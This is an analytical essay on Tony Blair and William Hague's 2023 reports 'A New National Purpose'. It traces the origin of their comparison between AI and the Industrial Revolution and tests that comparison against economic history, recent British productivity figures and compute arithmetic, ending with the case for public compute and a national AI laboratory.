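# Blair and Hague's comparison of AI with the Industrial Revolution in "A New National Purpose" (2023)

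## The two reports, their authors and the origin of the comparison

In February 2023 Tony Blair and William Hague, former leaders of rival British parties, called for a new kind of state organised around science and technology. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) argued that artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and climate technology had begun a revolution larger than the Industrial Revolution, the shift to mechanised, fossil-fuelled production that began in Britain in the mid-18th century. A second report with the same main title followed in June and dealt only with AI. The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation that Blair founded, published both.

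Tony Blair was Labour prime minister from 1997 to 2007. William Hague led the Conservative opposition for the first four of those years, lost the 2001 general election to Blair, and later became a cabinet minister and Leader of the House of Commons. A writer at Harvard Kennedy School (2023) recalled their weekly clashes at prime minister's questions, where the leader of the opposition questions the prime minister. James Phillips, who helped to write the report, announced it in *S&T*, a newsletter post, and told foreign readers it was like Barack Obama and Mitt Romney issuing a joint manifesto for science.

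Blair also gave a practical reason for the alliance, telling BBC radio that a programme of this kind had to cross party lines to outlast a change of government. In a joint article for The Times, which The Independent quoted, the pair wrote that the urgency of the matter called for a purpose "across political dividing lines". Much of the first day's coverage focused on a single proposal, digital ID cards, as the BBC News headline *Tony Blair and William Hague call for digital ID cards for all* suggests. Blair's government had tried to introduce identity cards, but the coalition that succeeded Labour scrapped the scheme. Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch called the new version one of the biggest assaults on privacy ever seen in the UK.

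The Institute advises governments around the world and develops policy, with a particular interest in technology. In *Technology for the Many*, Blair (2017) described its goal as a policy programme for people "in whatever Party" who wanted radical but realistic answers to technological change. A joint report with a Conservative fitted that aim.

### Britain in early 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Blair and Hague cited an estimate that it reached 100 million users in two months, faster than any earlier consumer app. Westgarth, another co-author of the report, noted that the Chancellor of the Exchequer was already using ChatGPT to write the introduction to his speeches. The BBC reported that Whitehall was warning officials not to write emails with it.

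Blair and Hague wrote of "almost 15 years of stagnant productivity growth", counting roughly from the financial crisis of 2008. Productivity here means output per hour of work, which in the long run sets how fast wages can rise. Later figures broadly support them, though "stagnant" is arguably too strong. According to *Is UK productivity growth low?* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, productivity in the market sector grew by an average of 0.5% a year between 2008 and 2025, below the rates in the United States and the euro area. The post's explanation fits the two politicians' argument less well. It attributes the unusual size of the British slowdown mainly to a steeper decline in manufacturing's share of the economy than in comparable countries, and then to Brexit, although it credits technology with the recent acceleration in the United States. The Resolution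 Foundation's *Forget the hype and gloom* (August 2026) describes a broad-based recovery in British productivity, which suggests that the long slump has eased.

On 7 February 2023, fifteen days before the first report came out, the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak used the UK government's *Making Government Deliver for the British People* (2023) to announce a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Science had not had a cabinet-level position for decades, according to Physics World's *Science elevated to cabinet position in UK government shake-up* (2023). Blair and Hague welcomed the department but doubted that it would be enough on its own, because other ministries held many of the important powers.

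The February report could not have caused the creation of the new department, which came first. But Blair's Institute had been pushing for something similar for some time. The 2017 paper for which Blair wrote the foreword already proposed a Department for Digital and Technology. Sunak's version lasted a little over three years. In July 2026 a new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, divided its work among other parts of government, which Dunlop called a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*.

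### What the reports cover

The February report, subtitled *Innovation Can Power the Future of Britain*, is the broader of the two. Blair and Hague picked out AI, biotech and climate tech as the fields that would shape the coming decades, and supported the choice with figures on falling costs. The cost of sequencing a full human genome had fallen from $100 million to $100 in just over 20 years, and the price of solar electricity had dropped by 89% between 2009 and 2019. They classed AI as a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for a technology, such as steam or electricity, that spreads through most of the economy and prompts further inventions.

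Blair and Hague argued that Britain had good universities and promising start-ups but was falling behind. It contributed 1.3% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading supercomputers, less than Finland or Italy, and its young technology companies tended to end up under foreign ownership. They proposed a "strategic state", smaller in scope but more effective, with science and technology at its centre. Their recommendations covered areas including health records, planning law and pension funds.

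In March OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, and a government-commissioned review of Britain's computing needs came out. In April ministers launched the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team for advanced AI. The second report, *A New National Purpose: AI Promises a World-Leading Future of Britain* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), appeared on 13 June. It praised the government's first steps and asked for far more. It proposed reorganising government to cope with AI, making Britain a leader in developing it safely, and using it in the economy and public services. Its best-known proposal is Sentinel, a national laboratory for testing and controlling advanced AI.

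Much of the June report concerns compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Training a model means adjusting a very large number of internal values until its outputs improve, which takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Ordinary processors are poorly suited to this, so developers use accelerators, specialised chips that do many calculations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which chipmakers first developed for video games. Macon-Cooney and colleagues date its importance for AI to 2012, when the image-recognition model AlexNet relied on GPUs for its breakthrough.

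Blair and Hague estimated that the compute behind leading models was doubling roughly every six months. Twenty doublings in ten years would multiply that compute by about a million. They did not expect the trend to hold in full. But even if computing power per pound doubled only every two years, the pace of Moore's law, five doublings in a decade would make a given model 32 times cheaper to train.

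This arithmetic explains the report's urgency about public computing. The foreword calls for Britain to reach exascale capacity (a billion billion calculations a second) within a year, whereas the government had planned on 2026. The report also warns that only a small group of people understood frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. They were mostly in private laboratories and "definitely not in the Whitehall system". British expertise depended heavily on one company, the American-owned Google DeepMind.

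### Who wrote them

Both covers present the work as a joint report by Blair and Hague, but the June report lists Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth as its authors, along with seven contributors. Blair and Hague signed the foreword.

The February report's web page names no staff authors, but when the report came out Phillips listed them as himself, Macon-Cooney, Stanley, Westgarth, Jess Northend, Jeegar Kakkad and Nitarshan Rajkumar. All four people who wrote the June report had therefore worked on the earlier one, and the two can reasonably be read as the product of one team whose attention narrowed to AI over four months.

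Phillips had the most direct experience of the government machinery that the reports proposed changing. He trained as a neuroscientist, with a doctorate from Cambridge, and was Boris Johnson's special adviser on science and technology from April 2020 to September 2022 (dates from Research Professional News, *James Phillips says funding agency must be protected from Treasury 'meddling'*). According to *Invert the order*, a seminar notice from the Research on Research Institute, he was one of the "weirdos and misfits" whom Johnson's team brought into Number 10. There he helped introduce rapid Covid tests and worked on setting up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research that he had called for in a 2018 newspaper article.

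Some of this reappears in the February report. Blair and Hague asked for ARIA to expand greatly and complained at length about Treasury micromanagement of research, the same danger that Phillips saw for ARIA. The overlap probably reflects both hard-won knowledge and an insider's effort to press an old case.

A biographical note to Macon-Cooney (2019), an article for the commentary service Project Syndicate, describes its author as a former Treasury economist and adviser to Blair who was then the Institute's head of technology futures. Macon-Cooney is the most likely link between the reports and their central historical comparison.

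### Where the comparison came from

Blair was making his argument about technology before he used the Industrial Revolution to explain it. In the 2017 foreword, which did not mention steam engines or factories, he wanted a revolution in public policy to match the one in technology. He predicted that the first party to master the subject would own the political future.

After a talk to technology founders in Silicon Valley in March 2019, Blair gave the interview in Quartz's *Tony Blair says politicians are hopelessly unprepared for the next Industrial Revolution*. He recommended comparing current technological change to the Industrial Revolution, because "once you frame it in that way, then politicians understand". He made the same comparison that year on a podcast from the venture-capital firm a16z. By all appearances Blair believed the comparison, but his remark to Quartz shows that he also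 valued it as a way to persuade ministers that technology belonged at the centre of politics rather than in a separate brief.

The Tony Blair Institute published the scholarly version of the comparison, *The Industrial Revolution, Politics and Public Policy*, in December 2019. Most of it is a political history of 19th-century Britain, from the machine-breaking Luddites and the first factory laws to the founding of the Labour Party. Its recurring theme is that politicians took generations to respond as technology remade working life, and that the parties that eventually adapted did well. The Institute wanted progressive politicians to move faster this time. It expected AI to underpin the coming changes, but the revolution it described as already under way was largely about smartphones, online platforms and social media.

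No author's name appears on the paper. In the same month, Macon-Cooney published his Project Syndicate article, which draws the same lesson in very similar words. The paper contains the line "Feats of engineering re-engineered society", and Macon-Cooney (2019) writes of "feats of innovation" that "re-engineer society". The similarity suggests that Macon-Cooney, later the lead author of the June report, at least contributed to the paper, though it does not prove that he wrote it.

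Blair then used the comparison regularly. During the pandemic, he and Yiu wrote in *The New Progressive Agenda* that the world had taken a century to reorganise itself around the Industrial Revolution and that even a decade would now be too long. ITPro's *Tony Blair calls out government's failure to adopt new tech* reports that he repeated the comparison at an online technology conference.

It also drew an early objection from Helen Thompson, a political economist at Cambridge, who replied to Blair in the New Statesman (2021). She allowed that the world might be living through something comparable to the start of the Industrial Revolution. If so, she wrote, the reason was the attempt to replace the energy basis of most economic activity within a few decades, which Blair had treated as one item in a list of innovations. Her point has some force, because the original revolution was in large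 part a change of fuel. In *The Future of Britain in an Era of the Three Revolutions*, Blair (2022) gave climate policy its own place beside technology and Brexit, though he still ranked technology first. He also called for a cross-party plan lasting at least a decade and promised a series of papers from the Institute. The February report belongs to the programme that followed.

The first footnote in "A New National Purpose" cites only the Institute's 2019 paper, which is based on the work of economic historians. The footnote supports the statement that the Industrial Revolution was one of the biggest events in human history, which is the uncontroversial half of the comparison. In the next paragraph, Blair and Hague predict that the new revolution will dwarf the old one, but they give no source for the prediction.

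By 2023 the policy attached to the comparison had changed. In 2019 the Institute wanted government to give up control and provide a platform for others to build on. Blair and Hague wanted government to develop its own general-purpose AI systems, so that Britain would not depend entirely on outside suppliers.

Blair has kept to the larger claim. After the June report, he again compared mastering the new technology to mastering the Industrial Revolution, in remarks carried by The Independent. In January 2024 he spoke of changes of "even greater magnitude", quoted in BBC News' *Blair: World is undergoing new Industrial Revolution*. He had made much the same prediction to Quartz in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

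## Is AI like the Industrial Revolution? The reports' claims tested against history

Blair and Hague made the comparison in both a newspaper article and a report on 22 February 2023, and their claim was much bolder in the report. In *Science Is the Single Issue All Our Dreams Depend On*, their article for The Times, Hague and Blair (2023) called the technology revolution "as huge in its implications as the 19th-century Industrial Revolution". In the report, they predicted that the technology revolution's consequences "will dwarf" those of the earlier one. A few paragraphs later they turned to AI and said it had the potential to exceed the impact of "the steam engine and electricity combined". The Tony Blair Institute had already made the bolder claim in 2019, when it described change "far beyond what was experienced during the Industrial Revolution".

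The second report, published in June, never uses the phrase "Industrial Revolution". It likens AI's impact to that of "the internal combustion engine, electricity and the internet", but its tone is no softer than the first report's. It calls AI potentially the most transformative technology in history. It treats nuclear weapons as the last technology of such power and cites the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warned against them. The nuclear comparison emphasises danger, which fits the report's proposal for Sentinel.

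These phrases combine several claims: that the change is at least as big as the Industrial Revolution, new in kind, and faster; that politics is again lagging behind it; and that Britain again has a chance to lead it. Each needs its own evidence, and some are much better supported than others.

### Size

The Industrial Revolution looks enormous in hindsight, but it was hard to see from year to year. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2020) put the growth of British output per worker at 0.43% a year between 1770 and 1800, 0.31% between 1800 and 1830, and 0.92% between 1830 and 1860.

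Modern Britain grew well above the pre-1830 rates even during the slump that Blair and Hague complained of. The slump was also shallower than they could have known, because the Office for National Statistics (ONS) had been overestimating hours worked and therefore underestimating output per hour. Taylor (2026), in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*, gives the corrected growth in output per hour for 2009 to 2019 as 1.3% a year, up from an earlier estimate of 0.7%.

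The Industrial Revolution was historic because growth kept going. It also coincided with a population boom that would once have made people poorer. According to Crafts, the pre-industrial economy could hold wages steady only if the population grew by less than about 0.5% a year. Between 1770 and 1820 the population grew by 1.13% a year, which would have cut real wages by about a quarter in the earlier economy, but real wages rose slightly.

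Whether AI's effect will be larger than the Industrial Revolution's depends heavily on how the effect is measured. AI would not have to add much to growth to beat steam's yearly contribution, which was about 0.4 percentage points at its height. The long-run result would be very hard to exceed. Blair and Hague described it as most of the world moving from extreme poverty to relative material abundance in little more than 200 years. Nobody could have shown in 2023, or can show now, that AI will exceed this.

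The best argument for a very large effect is that AI could speed up research. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) argued that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technical progress in the long run. AI could do the same if it makes researchers more productive, so Crafts thought it might be the basis of a fourth industrial revolution. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) also treats AI as a likely new method of invention, potentially as transformative as steam, electricity or computing.

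Blair and Hague's one relevant figure comes from Massachusetts Institute of Technology research suggesting that widespread use of AI in research and development could triple productivity growth. If Britain's productivity growth tripled from 1.3% a year, output per hour would double in about 18 years instead of 54. Growth in output per worker also roughly tripled around 1830, though from a far lower base. The research offers a possible mechanism for the bolder claim, but it describes what could happen if AI were widely adopted.

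The Times wording therefore has respectable scholarly company, as long as it comes with a "may". "Will dwarf" is a bet.

### Kind

According to Blair and Hague, earlier revolutions harnessed energy to mechanise physical labour, while the present one is "the first in history to automate cognition itself". Both claims need qualifying. Steam barely affected productivity before 1830, so for two generations the Industrial Revolution owed more to better machines, especially in textiles, than to a new source of power. Those machines replaced skill as well as muscle. Computers were taking over mental work such as arithmetic and record-keeping decades before ChatGPT, and Kishtainy counts information technology as a third industrial revolution.

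Still, there is some truth in the claim, since a payroll program does one narrow mental task and a language model can attempt thousands. But the claim weakens the comparison it is supposed to support. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the problem well: "When muscle power gave way to machine power, brain power took over." The post asks what is left for people to do if machines then take over from brains. On this view, comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution understates how much AI could change.

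British history fits the first half of that argument. In figures that Crafts takes from the historian Robert Allen, the number of lower-middle-class families rose from 253,000 in 1798 (8.6% of all families) to 649,000 in 1846 (15.4%). New kinds of work appeared as old ones vanished. If AI can do the new work too, the most reassuring lesson of the Industrial Revolution no longer applies. The more novel AI is, the less anyone can learn about it from history.

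Kishtainy is less worried, because much of the economy is physical. Machines would have to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers before they could replace people altogether. Kishtainy also cites the economist William Nordhaus, whose tests suggested that most conditions for runaway, machine-driven growth were far from met. But Nordhaus ran those tests before ChatGPT existed, so they are weak evidence about the AI of 2026.

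Adding steam to electricity is also odd. The Tony Blair Institute argued in 2019 that the machines of the Industrial Revolution mostly replaced workers, while electrification mostly helped them do more. By its own account, the two had nearly opposite effects on working people, so the combined comparison gives a sense of scale but doesn't indicate who gains.

### Speed

A technology can improve quickly, spread quickly, and raise output quickly. Blair and Hague's evidence was mostly about the first two. They cited a ten-billionfold increase since 2010 in the computing power used to train the most capable models, and ChatGPT's record-breaking growth in users. They were right about the pace of improvement, since the AI systems of late 2026 can do far more than the chatbot they were writing about.

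Steam's effect on output is a sobering precedent for AI. Crafts estimated how much steam added to growth in British output per worker, counting both the spread of engines and improvements in them.

| Period | Steam's contribution (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

The peak came nearly a century after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Early low-pressure engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places, and high-pressure engines did not become widespread until the second half of the 19th century. In 1830 steam was still such a small part of the economy that a 10% improvement in every engine in Britain would have raised national productivity by less than 0.2%.

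Crafts found that steam and electricity took a long time to raise productivity, and that information technology took less. A 2019 Tony Blair Institute paper made a similar contrast, calling the adoption of information technology "almost instantaneous". But people can adopt a technology long before it raises productivity. The same paper quotes the economist Robert Solow's 1987 joke that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

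By June 2023 Blair and Hague had an answer to this objection. They borrowed the "productivity J-curve" from the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. When a general-purpose technology arrives, firms spend heavily on retraining staff and reorganising work. Statisticians count the hours spent on this but miss much of what it produces, so measured productivity falls at first and rises steeply later. If a firm of 100 people takes five of them off their usual jobs to redesign its work around AI, its measured output per worker falls by about 5%, although nothing has gone wrong. If the redesign later lets the same staff produce 20% more, a chart of the firm's productivity will look like a J.

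The mechanism is plausible, but it also makes the prediction very hard to refute, because weak figures fit the bottom of the curve and strong figures fit the climb. Testing the prediction would require a date by which the climb should begin. Blair and Hague gave none, writing only that this "may well be the trajectory the world is on".

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects the transformative effects of AI to unfold "over decades", as he says in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on work with Sayash Kapoor. Their argument, which they published as a paper in 2025, rests on research into how innovations spread. A company can release a new model overnight, but hospitals, courts and firms take years to change their rules and habits. Narayanan and Kapoor do not use "normal" to mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and those are two of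 the three that Blair and Hague chose for their June comparison. The dispute is mainly about pace. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* suggests that even the "normal" view may end with machines able to replace people in much of their work, only later.

In the third quarter of 2026, British output per hour was 2.5% higher than a year earlier. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026), in *Q3 2026*, split this into a 2.0% rise in output and a 0.5% fall in hours worked. The 2.5% growth is good by recent standards, but the annual rate varies a lot. It was 4.1% in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.6% in the fourth. Output per hour has risen 8.8% since 2019, or roughly 1.2% a year, which is slightly below the corrected rate for the decade before. ChatGPT came out halfway through the period since 2019, but the average growth rate alone shows no sign of an effect.

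There are signs of AI elsewhere in the accounts. Britain's economy grew by 0.7% in the third quarter, its fastest rate in over two years, and the ONS named AI and cloud-computing firms among the drivers (Young, *UK economy grows 0.7 per cent in third quarter*, 2026). Computer programming grew by 4.4%. However, the ONS could not isolate how much AI and cloud computing had added to firms' turnover (EconoTimes, *UK GDP Growth Reaches 0.7% as Computer Programming Output Rises*, 2026). The comparison with steam also depends on AI raising output at the firms that use it, which suppliers' sales don't measure.

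None of this rules out that AI is already having a large effect. The ONS's correction for 2009 to 2019 was 0.6 percentage points a year, more than steam contributed at its peak. An AI effect of that size could go unnoticed in official figures for some time. In December 2025, Kishtainy judged that AI's contribution to productivity had been modest, but expected it to arrive faster than that of earlier technologies if information technology is any guide. A year later, that still seems a reasonable reading of the evidence.

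### Engels' pause

The Tony Blair Institute's 2019 paper has the most useful history in the series, on how long workers waited to share in the gains from growth. It draws on the economist Carl Benedikt Frey's book *The Technology Trap* to report that output per worker grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real weekly wages rose by 12%. That is about 0.6% a year for output per worker and 0.2% for wages. If wages had kept pace with output per worker, they would have been 30% higher by 1840.

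Frey's figures come from *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in a book published in 1845, just as the pause was ending. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

In Allen's explanation, new machinery made capital more valuable, so the rate of profit roughly doubled, from near 10% in the late 18th century to more than 20% by the middle of the 19th. Factory owners put much of that profit into more machinery, so on his account inequality helped finance the Industrial Revolution. Once the stock of capital had caught up with what the new technology required, wages began to rise with output.

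Economic historians disagree about nearly every number here. Using the same method as Allen, Crafts found that output per worker rose by 39%, and newer data give 38%. Historians disagree even more about wages. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate that wages rose by 35% between 1780 and 1840, and Gregory Clark estimates 46.5%, which would mean there was no pause. Allen rejected Clark's series as unconvincing, and Crafts saw no good reason to prefer either alternative.

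Crafts's main objection is subtler and concerns which prices to compare wages with. Measuring how well workers lived means comparing their pay with the cost of what they bought, much of it food. Measuring their share of national income means comparing their pay with the prices of what Britain produced, including cotton cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper. Workers fell behind for decades on the first measure but roughly kept up on the second, and labour's share of national income was about 61% in 1770 and 60% in 1860. Profits rose from 17% to 31% of national income, largely at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 22% to 9%.

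If Crafts is right, the Industrial Revolution is a poor precedent for machines taking income from workers as a class. It is still a precedent for machines badly hurting workers in particular trades. Handloom weavers' pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to a peak of 276 in 1805, then fell back to 75 by 1830. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

The 2023 reports included hardly any of this, although Blair and Hague thanked Frey in the acknowledgements. In the chapter that sets out the comparison, they admitted that some consequences of the Industrial Revolution "took generations to distil" and called for support for those whom economic change hits hardest, but they gave no wage figures. When they turned to jobs in June, they looked to the 1980s instead. They thought Britain had handled technological change badly in that decade and ended up with structural unemployment,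 higher inequality and political division.

The 1980s have some advantages as a parallel, since many voters remember them and they involved a modern welfare state. But high interest rates and the collapse of heavy industry also did much of the damage in that decade, so it is a less clear test of technology's effects than the choice suggests. The switch also made the comparison uneven, because readers saw the Industrial Revolution only as a measure of the possible gains and had to look to the 1980s for the harm.

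### The lag in politics

The claim that politicians were slow to respond has solid support in the 2019 paper. By the Tony Blair Institute's dating, the first factory opened at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1769 and the first law on factories followed in 1802, a gap of 33 years. That law limited apprentices to 12 hours of work a day. A ban on employing children under nine in cotton mills had to wait until 1819, and the foundations of free schooling for all until 1870. (The paper needs some care on details. It puts the deaths at Peterloo, where cavalry charged a reform meeting in 1819, at several hundred, while historians count fewer than twenty.)

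Yet Parliament could also move fast in this period. Luddites began breaking machines in 1811, and by early 1812 ministers had introduced a bill to punish them with death. An act of 1799 had already banned workers from bargaining together. Politicians took decades to protect children, even though they could act within months to protect property. The obvious reason, more than ignorance of technology, is that only about 10% of adult men in Britain could vote before 1832.

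Hague and Blair drew a simpler lesson for Times readers, that political debate took "decades to catch up" with the Industrial Revolution and that the state is always the last to change. Today's lag is much shorter. Their best evidence for it is that official advisers overlooked the transformer, the design behind modern language models, until ChatGPT made headlines, about five years after Google researchers published the design in 2017. Once ministers noticed, they had a taskforce within months. The parallel is fair as a warning against complacency, but today's lag comes from a shortage of technical staff in Whitehall rather than a Parliament of landowners.

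### Britain's chance to lead

Blair and Hague readily linked Britain's role in the first revolution to its prospects in this one. They wrote that the country had been home to one of humanity's great leaps and now needed to be "home to the next generation of discovery". The Tony Blair Institute had been more cautious in 2019, when it wrote that the engine of innovation is "no longer the national economy" as it was during the Industrial Revolution. Britain was an early exporter of new knowledge then, but many of the most important developments now happen in the United States, China and elsewhere in Europe, and any country can draw on them.

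The figures in that paper show how unusual Britain's old position was. Its share of Europe's iron production rose from about 8% in 1750 to nearly 60% a century later, when it also made around half of the world's cotton goods and mined 65% of the world's coal. Britain has no comparable position in AI. In the February report, Blair and Hague noted that the United States and China had more than half of the world's public supercomputing power, and conceded that Britain could not match either on scale. They suggested competing on quality instead, as Taiwan, South Korea and Israel do. Those are sensible models for a medium-sized country, but all three became rich by getting very good at parts of an industrial revolution that had started elsewhere, rather than by leading one.

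Both the 2019 paper and the February report contain a version of the idea that the countries that thrive are those that adopt new technology and adapt to it. This lesson is better supported than the one about leadership, and less flattering to Britain. In June, Blair and Hague reported that Britain was not among the top 15 countries for adopting industrial robots.

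## From the comparison to a rebuilt state, public compute and a national AI laboratory

Blair and Hague use the comparison with the Industrial Revolution to argue that technology is about to transform the economy and that countries whose governments adapt late will decline. They think the British state is badly organised to adapt, so they recommend that Britain rebuild its government around science and technology and own some of the most important technology itself.

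The comparison mainly supports the claim about scale. The other steps need separate evidence, and the history is evidence against the claim that a country falls behind if its government adapts late. Parliament took generations to respond to the factories, as the Tony Blair Institute stressed in 2019, yet Britain became the world's leading industrial power during that time. The delay did great harm to children in cotton mills but little to Britain's standing. Countries that were slow to adopt machinery did fall behind, but that is a reason to adopt AI, which a country could do without reorganising Whitehall.

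Blair and Hague's modern examples have a similar weakness. They named the United States, California and Ireland as places that had embraced technology and pulled ahead of Britain. But the profits that American multinationals book in Ireland inflate its output figures, and the success of Californian companies is poor evidence about how to organise a government.

Blair and Hague had better evidence that the British state was unprepared. Data from the Institute for Government, a think tank, suggested that the Treasury had no dedicated science and technology staff, although it closely controlled research spending. In June they added that the latest AI strategies from the government, Cambridge University and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, made little or no mention of large language models. These failings would matter even if AI proved no more important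 than the mobile phone.

The biggest jump in the argument is from the claim that AI will bring large change to the call for public ownership. A government could also respond by regulating AI, subsidising it or buying it from abroad. Blair and Hague put climate technology in the same revolution as AI, yet wrote that a heavily state-based approach to it was "not going to be the way forward". They wanted markets and incentives for climate technology, but government-led development for general-purpose AI. They treated AI differently because they feared depending on outside suppliers for it, a reason that doesn't depend on the comparison with the Industrial Revolution.

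If anything, the Industrial Revolution is a precedent for private investment. According to Allen, factory owners paid for much of the new machinery out of their own profits, so following the precedent literally would mean leaving AI to investors. The February report cites more useful precedents from later periods. The US government acted as a "buyer of first resort" for semiconductors in the 1960s and reusable rockets in the 2010s, and public research institutions helped to create Britain's life-sciences industry. These cases are good support for the state buying technology and funding research, but weaker support for it owning AI systems.

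### The strategic state

Blair and Hague wanted a science and technology unit that spanned Number 10 and the Cabinet Office, like the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Its staff would write one research strategy for all of government, prepare the prime minister's science meetings and use the prime minister's authority to clear obstacles in other departments. An attempt to set one up had stalled in 2021, when Phillips was an adviser in Number 10.

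Many of the other proposals are exemptions from normal government rules. The Treasury normally asks for a business case, an estimate of costs and benefits, before it releases money. Blair and Hague thought this suited roads and hospitals but made little sense for research with unpredictable results. They wanted scientists, including foreign reviewers, to judge research programmes, and the main funding bodies to have budgets lasting seven to ten years. Public laboratories would be exempt from the 2010 pay controls, and departments could hire specialists without a six-month recruitment process. Experts could also become "executive ministers", who would run programmes and answer to Parliament without the usual appointment to the House of Lords.

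The model for all these proposals was the Vaccine Taskforce, the team under the biotech investor Kate Bingham that secured Britain's Covid vaccines. It promised to buy several vaccines before anyone knew which would work, and accepted that some would fail. Blair and Hague called it the greatest success of Britain's pandemic response and attributed that success to its exemption from normal government processes.

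One success is weak evidence for a general rule. In the same emergency, ministers relaxed the rules for buying protective equipment, and the health department later wrote off billions of pounds' worth of it. Exemption alone can't explain why one effort went so much better than the other. The Vaccine Taskforce had a single goal and would know within months whether it had succeeded. Blair and Hague accepted in June that AI offered no such clear mission. Exemptions also lose some of their value as they become common, because an exempt team moves fast partly by going ahead of teams that have to wait.

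Governments also have to choose between funding laboratories and funding hospitals. In February, Blair and Hague objected to treating research as a cost "to be traded against other priorities". By June they were asking for sums on the scale of HS2, the high-speed railway, and proposing a review of other major spending commitments to find the money, which would mean trading research against other priorities. Their case is stronger on how research budgets are managed once ministers have set them. Officials were splitting the money into small annual pots and supervising each one, which makes it hard to plan a five-year experiment. Longer budgets and expert review would deal with that, and the Treasury could still decide the total.

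### Sovereign capability and the compute arithmetic

In February Blair and Hague argued that systems like ChatGPT would soon underpin the whole economy, so depending entirely on outside providers would put national security and competitiveness at risk. They recommended that the government "develop and procure" its own general-purpose AI for public services. A consortium of British firms would supply it at first, while a new public laboratory built up expertise. Blair and Hague thought policy might have only a few months left to help Britain catch up. Morrison reported in *Could the UK build a national large language AI model* that a senior executive at the telecoms company BT had made a similar argument to MPs, saying that Britain urgently needed its own language model.

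By June, Blair and Hague had shifted their emphasis to hardware. Besides the exascale supercomputer, the government's computing review had recommended a shared research facility with 3,000 accelerators. Blair and Hague replied that OpenAI had used ten times as many to train one model, and that the planned supercomputer would let the entire British state train roughly one model on the scale of GPT-4, four years after OpenAI had. They asked for 30,000 accelerators, and for rented machines if necessary to reach exascale within a year.

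Blair and Hague's own growth figures show how quickly such a purchase would become outdated. Suppose Britain buys a machine that, on the day it opens, has exactly the compute needed for a leading training run. The table shows how many times larger a leading run would later be if compute kept doubling every six months, and if it doubled only every two years.

| Years after opening | Doubling every six months | Doubling every two years |
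|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 256 | 4 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 32 |

At the faster pace, the frontier doubles every six months, so a tenfold larger order offsets 3.3 doublings, or about 20 months of growth. After that, the cluster of 30,000 accelerators would be the same size relative to the frontier as the cluster of 3,000 was at the start. Opening a machine two years sooner gains four doublings, which makes it 16 times larger relative to the frontier on its first day. By this calculation, the "within a year" deadline mattered more than the size of the order, and was probably harder to deliver.

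Britain could not have kept pace by buying more every year either. At the rate of Moore's law, cheaper computing would account for only five of the decade's 20 doublings. Higher spending would have to supply most of the other 15, and 15 doublings is a nearly 33,000-fold increase. At that rate, a training run that cost $100 million at the start would cost more than $3 trillion at the end, which no company could pay.

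So a fixed purchase of chips keeps a facility near the frontier for a year or two at most. The ability to train and study models of a certain size lasts longer. Better algorithms also let the same chips do more over time, as Blair and Hague pointed out, and testing a finished model takes far less compute than training it. For university researchers, 30,000 accelerators would have been a large gain even as the frontier advanced. Blair and Hague also proposed cloud credits for researchers and regular reviews of the facility's size, both of which suit an advancing frontier better than a single large purchase does.

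Four days after the June report came out, The Economist printed *How Britain can become an AI superpower* (2023) as a leader headlined "BritGPT". It was aimed at Rishi Sunak's plans and did not name Blair or Hague, but its objection applies to their proposals too. The Economist argued that British taxpayers could not keep up with the private sector "and should not try". Amazon was spending around $25 billion a year on compute, so it spent the cost of the supercomputer ministers had in mind for Edinburgh, £900 million ($1.1 billion), in about 16 days. The Economist wanted the government to attract commercial data centres with cheap, clean power and quicker grid connections.

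The Economist agreed that Britain urgently needed more advanced chips on its own soil, so the dispute is about who should pay for and own them. The best case for public ownership is that cloud companies are a poor fit for some users, such as academics without large grants, safety researchers, and departments with data too sensitive to send abroad. This is a decent argument for a research facility but a much weaker one for a British rival to ChatGPT, because the state would then be competing directly with the companies that spend the most.

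Blair's organisation has since come to share this view. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) calls a sovereign equivalent of ChatGPT "a mistake", because of the "sheer scale and capital required" to lead at the frontier. It attributes the idea to "many" and doesn't mention that the Institute published a version of it in February 2023. The Institute instead proposed a national laboratory that would adapt open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, for British hospitals and public services. Under that plan, Britain would own the tools and skills but could leave the most expensive training to others.

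Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) departs further from the 2023 position. It argues that Britain's gains from AI will be limited by physical constraints (energy, grid connections, factory floors and laboratory space) rather than by access to models. That fits the history of steam, which took decades to affect output even in the country that led the way.

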